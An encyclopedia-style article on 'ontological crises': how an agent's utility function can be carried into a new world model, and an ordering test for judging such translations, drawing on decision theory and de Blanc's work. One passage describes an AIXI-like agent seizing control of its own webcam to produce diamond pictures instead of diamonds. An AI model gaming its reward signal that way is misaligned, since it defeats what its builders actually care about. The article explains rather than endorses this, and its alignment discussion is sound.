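# Keeping Past Preference Orderings as a Test for Carrying Values into a New World Model

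## What it means to carry values into a new world model

The ordering test is a proposed way to check whether an agent has kept its values after its world model changes. If the agent preferred one situation to another before the change, it should still prefer that situation after learning to describe both in new terms. The test belongs to decision theory, which studies how an agent's beliefs, preferences and choices should fit together. It also borrows from the philosophy of science, where philosophers have long argued about what survives when one theory replaces another.

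An agent here is a person or thing that can choose between actions. It predicts the results of its actions using a *world model*, which is the set of states, objects and laws it uses to describe the world. Much of the literature uses the term "ontology" instead. A *state* is one way the world could be according to the model. In a model of a chess game, each arrangement of the pieces is a state.

The agent also has an *ordering*, which is its ranking of states from most to least preferred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. A *utility function* assigns numbers to states, with higher numbers for more preferred ones. If only the order matters, the traveller's numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or equally 100, 7 and −3. For a finite set of options, such numbers exist exactly when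 the agent can compare every pair and its comparisons are transitive, meaning that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C.

### The spare-change robot

In 2012 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, imagined a robot built to find and collect spare change around its owner's house. Its world model consisted of everyday objects that roughly obeyed high-school physics, plus some rudimentary psychology for the people and pets. Its utility function took descriptions in these terms as input, which was enough for collecting change. Then a prankster replaced the world model with one based on modern particle physics. The utility function needed a list of objects with shapes and colours but now received particles. The robot crashed with a domain error, meaning that the function had no value for the input it was given.

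Nothing in the house had changed, including the positions of the coins, and the robot's model was more accurate than before. The robot had lost only the ability to assign a utility to a state of the world. An agent is in an *ontological crisis* when its utility function is not defined on the states of its new model.

The term *ontological crisis* comes from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), and Pärnpuu's *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) credits de Blanc with first defining the problem. An agent has an old model, O₀, and a utility function U that assigns a number to each state of O₀. The agent comes to believe that a new model, O₁, describes its surroundings better. But U assigns no value to any state of O₁, so the agent cannot plan until it has a second utility function that does. A *translation* is a utility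 function on the new model meant to express the same values as the old one. De Blanc proposed producing translations by matching the two models by their structure and then carrying the old numbers across.

Some crises change an agent's world model much more than others. One of de Blanc's agents aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of the movement of atoms. It then receives a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic and may not appear at all. Another agent learns only that a corridor it thought had four positions has five.

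Dai told the story of the robot because people seem to be in a similar position. People's everyday models contain selves, other people and inert matter as basic ingredients, and the amount of pain someone feels is almost like a label attached to that person. Physics has no such labels. Most people keep the everyday model and use a formula from physics when they need one, without ever rebuilding their preferences on top of physics. That works well enough for now, but Dai doubted it would keep working in a world where minds could be copied or merged.

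Pärnpuu gives a more familiar human case, a devout Christian who loses her faith and needs a new basis for goals such as helping the poor. This case probably does not fit the definition. As Dai had already observed, a world with people and things but no God is close to a special case of the believer's own model, with the number of gods set to zero. Her old preferences still apply to states of that kind, even if she no longer likes the actions that follow from them. Compared with the robot's problem, hers comes more from a mistaken belief than from a missing input.

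### Why a translation needs a test

A designer could try to avoid the problem by defining utility on what the agent perceives, since the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximising the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about changes in its surroundings, and the reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Eliezer Yudkowsky's website Arbital, gives the example of an agent like AIXI that wants pictures of diamonds. The agent could get them by taking control of its own webcam, without adding any diamonds to the world.

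The same article describes a failure that is harder to notice than a crash. Suppose an agent's utility function counts carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, a reasonable definition of diamond, but the agent can only entertain hypotheses in which the world consists of classical atoms. When evidence for nuclear physics arrives, the agent's simplest remaining explanation is that it lives in an atomic world containing an enormous computer, which simulates nuclear and quantum physics to produce the input to its webcam. The agent therefore tries to maximise diamond outside the simulation. It behaves just as it would if it accepted nuclear physics but considered every possible world made of quarks equally good. The common-sense response would be to decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons (plus electrons) and carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility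 rebinding and lists a general formula for it as an open problem.

Failures that are hard to notice are also more dangerous than obvious ones like a robot crashing, which at least shows its owner that something is wrong. Pärnpuu reproduces a table in which the researcher Stuart Armstrong rated the danger of the possible results of an ontological crisis in an AI. He rated the danger "none" if the AI can make no sense of the world at all, and highest if the change adds a lot of noise to the utility function, because people would find it difficult to notice.

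The agent also cannot determine which translation is right from the success of its new model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from a problem they associate with the philosopher W. V. Quine: two models can make exactly the same predictions about everything observable and still have very different internal structures. The robot can have every reason from observation to accept particle physics and still not know which arrangements of particles it should care about. It needs a further standard to decide, and the ordering test is one candidate.

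### The test in symbols

Let U be the old utility function and V a translation. An *old case* is a situation the old model could represent, whether or not the agent ever met it. A coin on top of the fridge is an old case for the robot even if no coin has ever been there. For each old case x, write x′ for its counterpart, the state of the new model that corresponds to it. V passes the ordering test if, for every pair of old cases x and y,

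*V*(*x*′) ≥ *V*(*y*′) exactly when *U*(*x*) ≥ *U*(*y*).

The new function must rank the counterparts in the same order as the old function ranked the old cases, with ties exactly where the old function had them.

Suppose the robot's old model has just three states: a single coin is in the collecting jar, under the sofa, or down the drain. The robot likes the jar best, and it prefers the sofa to the drain because it may still get the coin out from under the sofa later. Suppose also that each state has exactly one counterpart in particle physics. Here are two translations an engineer might try.

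| Where the coin is | Old utility U | Translation A | Translation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the jar | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Under the sofa | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Down the drain | 0 | −3 | 0 |

Translation A passes because it still ranks the jar above the sofa and the sofa above the drain, even though its numbers are very different from the old ones.

Translation B fails the test, although it seems a sensible way to express "collected change" in physical terms and gives the best state its old value. The engineer arrived at B by counting the metal atoms inside the jar, in units that make one coin worth 10. This gives the drain and the sofa the same value, so V(drain′) ≥ V(sofa′) is true, while U(drain) ≥ U(sofa) is false. A robot running on B that could not reach the jar would do nothing to stop a coin rolling out from under the sofa and into the drain.

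The words "exactly when" matter because a weaker test, requiring only that V(x′) ≥ V(y′) *if* U(x) ≥ U(y), would allow Translation B. It would also allow a function that assigns zero to every state, because a tie satisfies "at least as good" in both directions. An agent with the all-zero function is indifferent to everything, but its preferences are consistent, so requiring consistency would not rule it out. The full test does rule it out if the old ordering contains at least one strict preference.

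Sarah Constantin came close to this test in *Extension & Universality* (2015), which discusses how a learning agent's concepts should change. One of its proposals is that the best decision under the old concepts should remain the best under the new ones. Another, for cases where the new model only adds elements to the old one, is that the value function should assign the old elements the same values as before. The ordering test is stronger than the first proposal and weaker than the second. Translation B satisfies the first proposal when all three places are available, because the jar is still the best of them, but it fails the ordering test. Translation A passes the ordering test but would fail the second proposal, because its numbers have changed. The first proposal becomes equivalent to the ordering test if it covers every possible menu of old cases, including menus of two, because an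 agent's choices from pairs reveal its whole ranking.

Constantin also had a different use in mind. *Extension & Universality* treats the preservation of old choices as a condition on which conceptual changes an agent should want to make. The ordering test applies after the agent has accepted the new model, presumably on the evidence, and tests only the translation of its values into that model. An agent would be mistaken to reject particle physics because it could not yet identify coins in it.

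Assuming one counterpart for each old case was a simplification. In a real particle model, a vast number of arrangements correspond to "the coin is in the jar". This is a *split*, where one old case corresponds to several new states. In a *merge*, several old cases correspond to one new state. For example, someone who thinks the morning star and the evening star are two bodies may prefer a probe landing on the first to a probe landing on the second, but after learning that both are Venus, they have only one landing left to value. Armstrong calls a one-to-many relation between the states of two models a refinement, and a many-to-one relation a coarse-graining. The formula as written doesn't cover splits, because there is no single x′ to put into it. It also doesn't cover merges of cases that the agent ranked differently. No translation can pass then, because V would have to give one state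 two numbers.

### What makes the test attractive

Once the counterparts are known, anyone can run the test. A thousand old cases form 499,500 pairs, but because preferences are transitive, it is enough to sort the cases by their old utility and compare each with the next, which takes 999 comparisons. Each failure involves a specific pair, such as the sofa and the drain, which usually gives the engineer some idea of what went wrong.

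The test also requires no theory of what is good. It uses the agent's own earlier ranking as its standard, so people who disagree about whether there are moral facts can run it and get the same result. However, it accepts faithful translations of bad values as well as good ones. If the robot had liked coins best when they were down the drain, it would still put them there after a correct translation.

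Another idea is that learning what something is made of is no reason to stop caring about it. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives the example of someone who prefers a warm summer to a cold winter, and who should still prefer it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Pärnpuu states the general aim that a change in an agent's model should not change the effect of its goals. Before the agent acts, we cannot directly observe whether that effect has changed, but we can compare the agent's preference rankings under the old and new models.

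Anyone who applies the test to a real change of model must first decide whether to check only the agent's old ranking of definite outcomes or also its ranking of *lotteries*, which are options that yield different outcomes with stated probabilities. The user also needs a *map*, a rule that says which states of one model correspond to which states of the other, and must judge how closely old results should hold under a new theory, for which the history of physics offers some guidance. Some old preferences will have rested on factual mistakes, and the user must decide whether to preserve them. When one old state splits into several, the user needs a way to value the new states, and when old states merge, a way to give up a distinction that the agent once cared about. The new model may also contain possibilities with no counterpart in the old one. It may even replace chance with branching, as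 in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where every possible outcome happens in some branch of the world. Many different utility functions will usually still pass the test after these choices, so the user needs some further reason to pick one, and must decide how strongly a pass supports the claim that the agent's values came through intact.

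## Deciding which old preferences the test must check

The ordering test compares a translation with the old ordering, but "the old ordering" can mean several things. An engineer repairing the spare-change robot could use its ranking of every situation its old model could represent, or only the choices it actually made. She could include or exclude its ranking of gambles. She could also treat its preferences as being about actions instead of results. A translation can pass the test under one of these readings and fail under another.

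### How many old cases to include

Suppose the robot has never seen a coin go down the drain. If the engineer tests only situations the robot has seen, she compares only the jar with the sofa. A translation that ranks the drain above the jar would pass, and the robot would start dropping coins down the drain. Testing only the robot's past choices is even weaker. If the robot could always reach the jar, even Translation B would pass, because those choices never showed how the robot ranks the sofa and the drain.

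In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much one could learn about an agent's goals from unlimited data on its behaviour. They described goals by a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. If the agent always acts optimally, its behaviour constrains the rewards in the states it visits. In other states, the rewards could be almost anything, as long as the agent would not gain by leaving the states it usually visits.

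They also considered using a reward function in a new environment where some actions have different effects. A reward function inferred only from the agent's old behaviour can fit all of that behaviour and still give those actions any expected reward. The proof assumes that rewards may depend on the state an action leads to. A new world model changes what the agent expects its actions to do, even though the environment stays the same, so old choices could be an equally poor guide.

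These results favour testing every old case, but that has a drawback too. The robot's formula may assign a utility to a jar holding a trillion coins, although nobody thought about such a jar when writing the formula. Keeping that number could preserve an accident of how the formula was written. The engineer might also leave out cases where the old theory was inaccurate, as physicists do when they compare theories.

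The tester can't read a person's preferences from a formula. Some economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose, a view called revealed preference theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers instead treat a preference as a judgement that explains choices. On that view, the tester can ask people about situations they have never faced, though they may not have an answer.

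### Order alone or the ranking of lotteries

An agent might assign utility 0 to its worst outcome, 0.5 to a middle one and 1 to its best. If a translation assigns 0, 0.9 and 1 to the corresponding outcomes in the new world model, it passes the ordering test because the order is the same.

Now the agent must choose between the middle outcome for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. An agent that maximises *expected utility* multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total.

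| Option | Old expected utility | New expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome for certain | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 70% best, 30% worst | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The agent used to take the lottery and now takes the middle outcome. It makes the same switch whenever the lottery's chance of the best outcome is between 50% and 90%. A test that checks only the order of the outcomes therefore passes a translation that changes the agent's behaviour.

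Translation A, which changed the values of the jar, sofa and drain from 10, 4 and 0 to 100, 7 and −3, has this problem. Suppose the robot can try to hook a coin out from under the sofa, with a 30% chance of getting it into the jar and a 70% chance of knocking it down the drain. Under the old function, trying is worth 3 and leaving the coin alone is worth 4, so the robot leaves it. Under Translation A, trying is worth 27.9 and leaving it is worth 7, so the robot always tries and, on average, loses seven in ten of the coins it would have left alone.

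A stricter version, the *lottery test*, requires the translation to rank all lotteries over the old cases as before. The engineer doesn't need to check these infinitely many lotteries one by one. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how lotteries can measure the gaps in value between outcomes. Suppose the traveller who ranked Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's value must then be 3/4 if Amsterdam's is 0 and Cardiff's is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam's is 1 and Cardiff's is 5.

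The choice of scale and zero point is arbitrary, but nothing else is. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved this for any agent whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions. For such an agent, a translation passes the lottery test exactly when there are numbers *a* and *b*, with *a* above zero, such that for every old case x

*V*(*x*′) = *a* · *U*(*x*) + *b*.

The engineer works out how far each case lies along the scale from worst to best. The robot's sofa was at 0.4, but Translation A moves it to about 0.1 and so fails the test. With a thousand old cases, she needs 998 comparisons, about as many as for the test on order.

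Two of the four conditions are that the agent can compare every pair of lotteries and that its comparisons are transitive. The third, continuity, is roughly that no outcome is so bad that the agent would give up a likely improvement to avoid even a tiny chance of it. The fourth, independence, requires that if two lotteries share a part, changing that part in the same way in both does not affect which one the agent prefers.

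People often violate independence. The economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known example in the 1950s. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each. No utility function makes both preferences maximize expected utility, so the formula above does not apply to these people. A tester could still compare their old and new rankings of lotteries directly.

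If every action had only one possible result, the order of outcomes would be enough to settle every choice. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that the sizes of the gaps between outcomes also matter when results depend on chance. In its example, one action always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives an even chance of losing 10 or winning some positive amount. The order of the three outcomes is the same for any positive win, but the gamble is worth taking only if the win is above 10.

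The gaps can also matter without any gambling. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) considered developers who choose between language models by asking people which of two responses to a prompt is better. One model fixes a dangerous medical error in its response to one prompt, while another slightly improves the style of its responses to two others. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, although the medical fix matters far more. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no method using only such comparisons can always find the model the developer likes best.

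Their result does not count against the ordering test if each old case is a complete situation. A developer with a full ranking of whole models could take the top one. The problem arises when the tester ranks parts of a situation separately. A tester who knows that the robot prefers more coins to fewer, and an unhurt cat to a hurt one, still does not know how many coins it would give up to spare the cat.

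Some agents cannot say how they rank lotteries, but the tester can try to use their mistakes to measure the gaps in value between options. If people confuse two options more often when the options are close in value, their error rate indicates the size of the gap. Under a standard model of such errors, Skalse and colleagues found that a judge who makes mistakes reveals more than a perfect one, who gives only the order. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that error rates measure importance. Nearly everyone would choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice, and a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with it, so the error rates would be the same.

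They instead asked people how much they would pay for the better response, and collected over 25,000 judgements. A model trained on these amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices. The first model had the advantage of training on the same kind of data it was tested on, but it could not have done so well if the amounts had been mostly noise.

### Outcomes, acts or propositions

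So far the old cases have been outcomes. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory starts instead from preferences over *acts*, which assign an outcome to each way the world might turn out. For example, going out without an umbrella gives a comfortable walk if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. Savage showed that if an agent's ranking of acts meets certain conditions, the ranking determines the agent's probabilities and utilities.

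Preferences over acts are hard to use in the ordering test. Savage's theory requires an agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that produces a miserable *wet* stroll when it does not rain. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to making agents rank things they consider impossible. A tester would also have to find counterparts for these acts in the new model. And a better model should change how an agent ranks its acts. If the robot learns that its magnet does not attract coins, it should stop using the magnet, even though its values have not changed.

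The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory in which agents rank *propositions*, such as "the coin is in the jar" or "I pick up the coin". The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its central theorem, so it is known as the Jeffrey-Bolker theory. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. Suppose the robot thinks a coin that rolls off the table has a 3/4 chance of ending up under the sofa, which is worth 4, and a 1/4 chance of going down the drain, which is worth 0. Then "a coin rolls off the table" is worth 3.

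Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that in Bolker's version every proposition can be divided further, so the division never reaches a complete description of a world. For example, someone may like the idea of a swim with friends, but that proposition includes swims in which she gets cramp, and some of those in which she drowns. Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, uses Bolker-Jeffrey theory to argue that preferences need no fixed set of complete worlds.

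This is attractive when a world model changes, because the new model replaces the complete descriptions. The robot may still be able to consider propositions such as "the coin is in the jar" under both models, and the test can compare those. Such propositions are also easier to have views about. People can compare events fairly easily but can hardly compare entire descriptions of the world, according to a remark in the discussion in *Probability is real and value is complex*, another LessWrong post on the theory. The agent also doesn't have to rank impossible gambles, such as one in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. Lottery tests can require this because they attach arbitrary probabilities to outcomes.

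However, the ranking of propositions depends on beliefs as well as values. Suppose the robot values a coin in its owner's pocket at 2. It then prefers a coin rolling off the table, worth 3, to a coin in the pocket. If the robot learns from better physics that only a quarter of the rolling coins stop under the sofa, rolling off the table is worth 1 and the preference reverses, even though the robot's values for the sofa, the drain and the pocket have not changed. A fair test using propositions would have to compare the two rankings under the same probabilities.

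Even a full ranking of propositions may not reveal which probabilities the agent was using. For example, an agent facing one good and one bad outcome might consider them equally likely, with utilities of 1 and −1, or consider the good one three times as likely, with utilities of 2/3 and −2. Both descriptions give the same ranking of every proposition, and in both the agent's overall expectation is 0. Broome shows that, in general, the ranking fixes utility only up to a change of the form (*aU* + *b*)/(*cU* + *d*), with some restrictions on the constants, and the probabilities change to match. If utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, the ambiguity shrinks to the usual choice of scale and zero point. Otherwise the tester needs separate evidence about what the agent believed.

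### Agents without a single ordering

Some agents cannot compare every pair of old cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone should have to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so no single translated utility function can leave the pair unranked.

One remedy is to test only the comparisons the agent has made. The translation must keep every strict preference and every tie, but may rank the remaining pairs in any way. This works if the agent's preferences are *coherently extendible*, meaning that someone could fill in the gaps without creating a contradiction. Jeffrey thought that rationality requires preferences to be coherently extendible, but not complete.

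But filling a gap can change what the agent does. Suppose a translation gives literacy and long life the same value. If someone adds a small bonus to the literacy option, the new agent will prefer it. The old agent might have found the choice just as hard with the bonus as without it.

To keep the gaps, the tester can use several utility functions at once. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences over lotteries if those preferences satisfy the other standard conditions. The agent ranks one option at least as high as another only if every function does. One function might give literacy 2 and long life 1, and another the reverse, so adding a bonus of 0.1 to either option would not make them agree. The translation is then also a set of functions, and it passes if they agree about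 the counterparts exactly where the old functions agreed about the old cases.

Cyclic preferences are harder to preserve. Someone who compares cars by whichever feature stands out in each pair might choose car A over B for its speed, B over C for its safety, and C over A for its looks. To preserve these choices, a translation would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible. A trader could also exploit this person by repeatedly charging a small fee to swap their current car for one they prefer.

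The test can still use the consistent part of her preferences. *The transitive core* (Nishimura, 2018) gives a rule for finding it. Option X ranks at least as high as option Y in the core if every option the agent ranks at least as high as X also ranks at least as high as Y, and X ranks at least as high as every option that Y does. Suppose there is also a car D that the buyer chooses over all the others. The core keeps D above A, B and C, but drops the three preferences in the cycle. For example, it drops A over B because she chooses C over A but not over B. *The Rational Core of Preference Relations* (Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok, 2018) defines a similar core for lotteries that also satisfies independence, which could help with people who choose as in Allais's example.

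A core may be very small. If D were not for sale, the buyer's core would rank none of the three cars against another, and every translation would pass. Nishimura also treats cycles as the result of mistakes, and inferring values from mistaken choices raises its own problems. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) describes an agent by two relations instead of a single ranking, one for the comparisons it finds obvious and one for its choices. The obvious comparisons are transitive but may have gaps, while the choices cover every pair but may form cycles. A tester could require a translation to keep all the obvious comparisons, and could give the other choices less weight.

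### Which version to use

The lottery test over outcomes is the best choice for an agent like the robot, which has an explicit utility function and actions that can fail. The engineer can calculate the old utility of any case, so she has no reason to check only the situations the robot has met. She can set aside the strange cases that nobody intended. She also doesn't have to separate the robot's beliefs from its values, which she would have to do if the test compared acts or propositions.

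The test on order alone is still useful as a first check. A guaranteed outcome is a lottery with a probability of 100%, so any translation that fails the order test also fails the lottery test. The order test is also fairer for agents with no settled attitude to risk, because it does not require preferences they never had.

A test on past choices makes sense when those choices are the only evidence, for instance when the agent can no longer answer questions, but passing it then gives little assurance about new situations. A test on preferences between propositions suits agents that never had a set of complete states, which probably includes people. For most people, the most a tester can reasonably ask a translation to keep is probably their clear comparisons between familiar events.

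## Finding the old situations in the new model

Every version of the ordering test compares old cases with their counterparts in the new model. In the examples so far, the counterparts were given. But the engineer repairing the spare-change robot has a vast list of particle arrangements, with no labels such as "coin in the jar". She needs a map showing which arrangements correspond to which old states.

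### Why the map must come first

Suppose an engineer proposes a utility function that gives each state one point for every gram of dust on a bookshelf. The function has nothing to do with coins, but it passes the ordering test if she can choose the map freely. She matches "in the jar" with a state that has 10 grams of dust on the shelf, "under the sofa" with a state that has 4 grams, and "down the drain" with a clean shelf. The dust function then ranks the three counterparts correctly. It also gives them the old utilities of 10, 4 and 0, so it passes the lottery test too.

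This trick works for almost any function. If the old cases have *k* different levels of utility and the new function has at least *k* levels, we can choose *k* of the new levels and pair them with the old ones in order, from lowest to highest. We can then match each old case with a state on the corresponding new level. The new function ranks these counterparts as the old function ranked the old cases, although cases with equal utility may have to share a counterpart. If the new function has fewer than *k* levels, no map can make it pass, so when the map can be chosen freely, the test only checks whether the new function has enough levels.

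The mathematician Max Newman made a similar argument in 1928 against the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had held that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman replied that any collection with the right number of things can have any given structure, because we can always define relations among the things that produce it. Bueno and Meier (2019) explain in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* that someone who knew only the structure would then know little more than how many objects there are.

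The same problem affects research on artificial neural networks. Researchers often try to show that a network carries out a certain algorithm by mapping its internal activity to the algorithm's steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly weak assumptions, a flexible enough map can match any network to any algorithm. They also tested language models with random weights on a task that requires working out which person in a sentence receives something. The untrained models could not do the task, yet flexible maps matched them perfectly to an algorithm for it.

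Restricting the maps to linear functions prevents this, but networks may store some information in non-linear ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. But they found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so a map's simplicity may be some evidence in its favor.

The engineer must therefore justify her map without relying on the translation she is testing. She should also settle on the map before she looks at the translation's numbers, or she may be tempted to adjust the map until the translation passes.

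### Maps that preserve behaviour

The dust map is absurd because dust does not behave like a coin. When the robot moves a coin from the sofa to the jar, six grams of dust do not land on the bookshelf. A better map would be consistent with what the two models predict about the results of actions.

A *homomorphism* is a function from one system to another that preserves structure in this way. Here φ(*s*) is the old state that corresponds to a new state *s*. If φ is a homomorphism, the engineer gets the same answer whether she works out the result of an action in the new model and then translates it into the old one, or translates the starting state first and works out the result in the old model. An *isomorphism* is a homomorphism that pairs the states one to one, so she can also translate back without losing anything.

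A *bisimulation* is a relation between the states of two systems. Related states must give the same observations, and for each step one system can take, the other must have a matching step that leads to a related state. An observer who sees only the outputs then cannot tell which system is running.

Models with chance need a version of these ideas that uses probabilities. A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability that each action leads from one state to another, which depends only on the current state and the action. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, define homomorphisms from a detailed process to a simpler one. If P gives the probabilities in the detailed process and P′ those in the simpler one, the map must satisfy

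P′(φ(*s*), *a*′, φ(*t*)) = the sum of P(*s*, *a*, *u*) over all states *u* with φ(*u*) = φ(*t*),

where *a*′ is the simpler process's version of the action *a*. Suppose a nudge sends a coin from the table into any of a million particle arrangements that the map labels "under the sofa". If those arrangements have a total probability of 3/4, the simpler process must also give "under the sofa" a probability of 3/4.

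Ravindran and Barto also require each action to earn the same reward in both processes. An agent in an ontological crisis can't check this, because it has no rewards in the new model until it has a translation. The engineer can use the condition on probabilities to find the map, then use the condition on rewards to define the new rewards.

Exact homomorphisms are rare, so Ravindran and Barto also allow approximate ones, in which the simpler process uses averages. They point out that an approximate homomorphism exists between any two processes, even unrelated ones, so "approximate" means little without a measure of the error. They give a limit on how much an agent can lose by planning in the simpler process.

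Suppose the rewards match and lie between 0 and 1, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the total value of a plan is between 0 and 10. If the map puts up to 5% of the probability in the wrong place at each step, the limit on the loss is 9, which is hardly a guarantee. At 0.5%, the limit falls to 0.9. The actual loss can be much smaller, but the engineer can't count on that.

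In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) study maps between causal models, which consist of variables and equations for how those variables affect one another. In one example, a detailed model contains 99 voters and two advertisements that may influence them. A simpler model replaces the individual votes with totals for three groups of 33. If the simpler model is a faithful *causal abstraction*, running an advertisement in it gives the same totals as running the advertisement in the detailed model and adding up each group's votes. But changing one particular person's vote has no clear equivalent in the simpler model, so the definition also has to specify which interventions count.

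Under an earlier definition, two unrelated models could each count as an abstraction of the other if each had only one possible starting condition and nobody intervened. Beckers and Halpern fixed this by requiring agreement under all starting conditions and by letting the map between states determine which interventions match. They also required every state of the simpler model to have a counterpart in the detailed one. The engineer should likewise compare her two models under many actions and circumstances. If she compared them only while the robot was off, she could match the coin in the jar with almost anything in the house that stayed still.

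Probabilities offer another kind of evidence. Armstrong, in *"Generalised" models*, requires that the sets of states linked by a map have equal probability. If each particle arrangement corresponds to one old state, all the arrangements labelled "jar" must together be as probable as "jar" was. A better model will often change the probabilities, so Armstrong divides most changes of model into two steps, one that describes the same situations in finer detail and another that corrects the probabilities. Matching probabilities are weak evidence by themselves, because unrelated situations can be equally likely, such as a coin being in the jar and the neighbours being at home.

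### Why a pullback always passes

Suppose the engineer has found an exact map φ that gives every new state one old state and leaves no old state out. She can then give each new state the utility of its old state, so that V(*s*) = U(φ(*s*)). This translation is the *pullback* of U along φ, and it passes the ordering test automatically:

If *x*′ is a counterpart of *x*, then φ(*x*′) = *x*, so V(*x*′) = U(φ(*x*′)) = U(*x*).

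Likewise V(*y*′) = U(*y*), so V(*x*′) ≥ V(*y*′) exactly when U(*x*) ≥ U(*y*).

The pullback also passes the lottery test, because it keeps the old numbers. When an old case has several counterparts, the engineer can pick any of them, because they all get the same value. Whether they should get the same value is a separate question about splits.

The proof doesn't assume that φ is a good map. If φ labelled the arrangements with a coin in the jar as "drain" and those with a coin in the drain as "jar", the pullback would still pass the test, even though it would make the robot throw coins down the drain. The engineer therefore can't use the test to check whether a pullback is right. The test is more useful for translations built without φ, such as Translation B, which the engineer wrote by counting metal atoms in the jar. Checking such a translation against an independent map can show that it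 is wrong.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc proposed an algorithm that uses only the structure of the two models to find a map between them. It applies to *finite state models*, which have a limited number of hidden states. At each step the agent chooses an action, the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. For each action *x*, a matrix T*ˣ* lists the probabilities of moving between states. Another matrix, A, lists the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

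The algorithm looks for a map φ from new states to old ones and a map from old states to new ones, which de Blanc calls φ⁻¹. Both are *stochastic*, meaning they can map one state to several counterparts with different probabilities. Despite its name, φ⁻¹ need not exactly undo φ.

De Blanc wanted each model to be able to simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, the algorithm translates the starting state into the old model with φ, takes the action there and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. It compares this prediction with the new model's own, then repeats the process in the other direction. It also compares the observations that the two models predict.

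The measure of disagreement is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For true probabilities *p* and approximate ones *q*, it is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all outcomes. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same, and large if the approximation gives a low probability to something that is actually likely. Writing D for the divergence summed over a matrix's columns, the algorithm tries to minimise

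Σ*ₓ* D(T₁*ˣ* ‖ φ⁻¹T₀*ˣ*φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ*ₓ* D(T₀*ˣ* ‖ φT₁*ˣ*φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

De Blanc's printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ where this one has A₀φ, and φA₁φ⁻¹ where this one has A₁φ⁻¹. That must be a slip, because the dimensions don't match. In the example below, φ⁻¹ has four columns and A₀ has three rows, so φ⁻¹A₀ is undefined. In the text, De Blanc says A₀φ should be close to A₁, which works dimensionally.

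The example is the corridor that an agent thought had four cells but actually has five. The agent can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. De Blanc ran the algorithm ten times from random starting values, improving the maps in small steps. The runs found several different solutions, and this was the best φ:

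| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends match the ends, and the new middle cell is divided about equally between the two old inner cells. The map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, is less tidy:

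| | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New cell 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New cell 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

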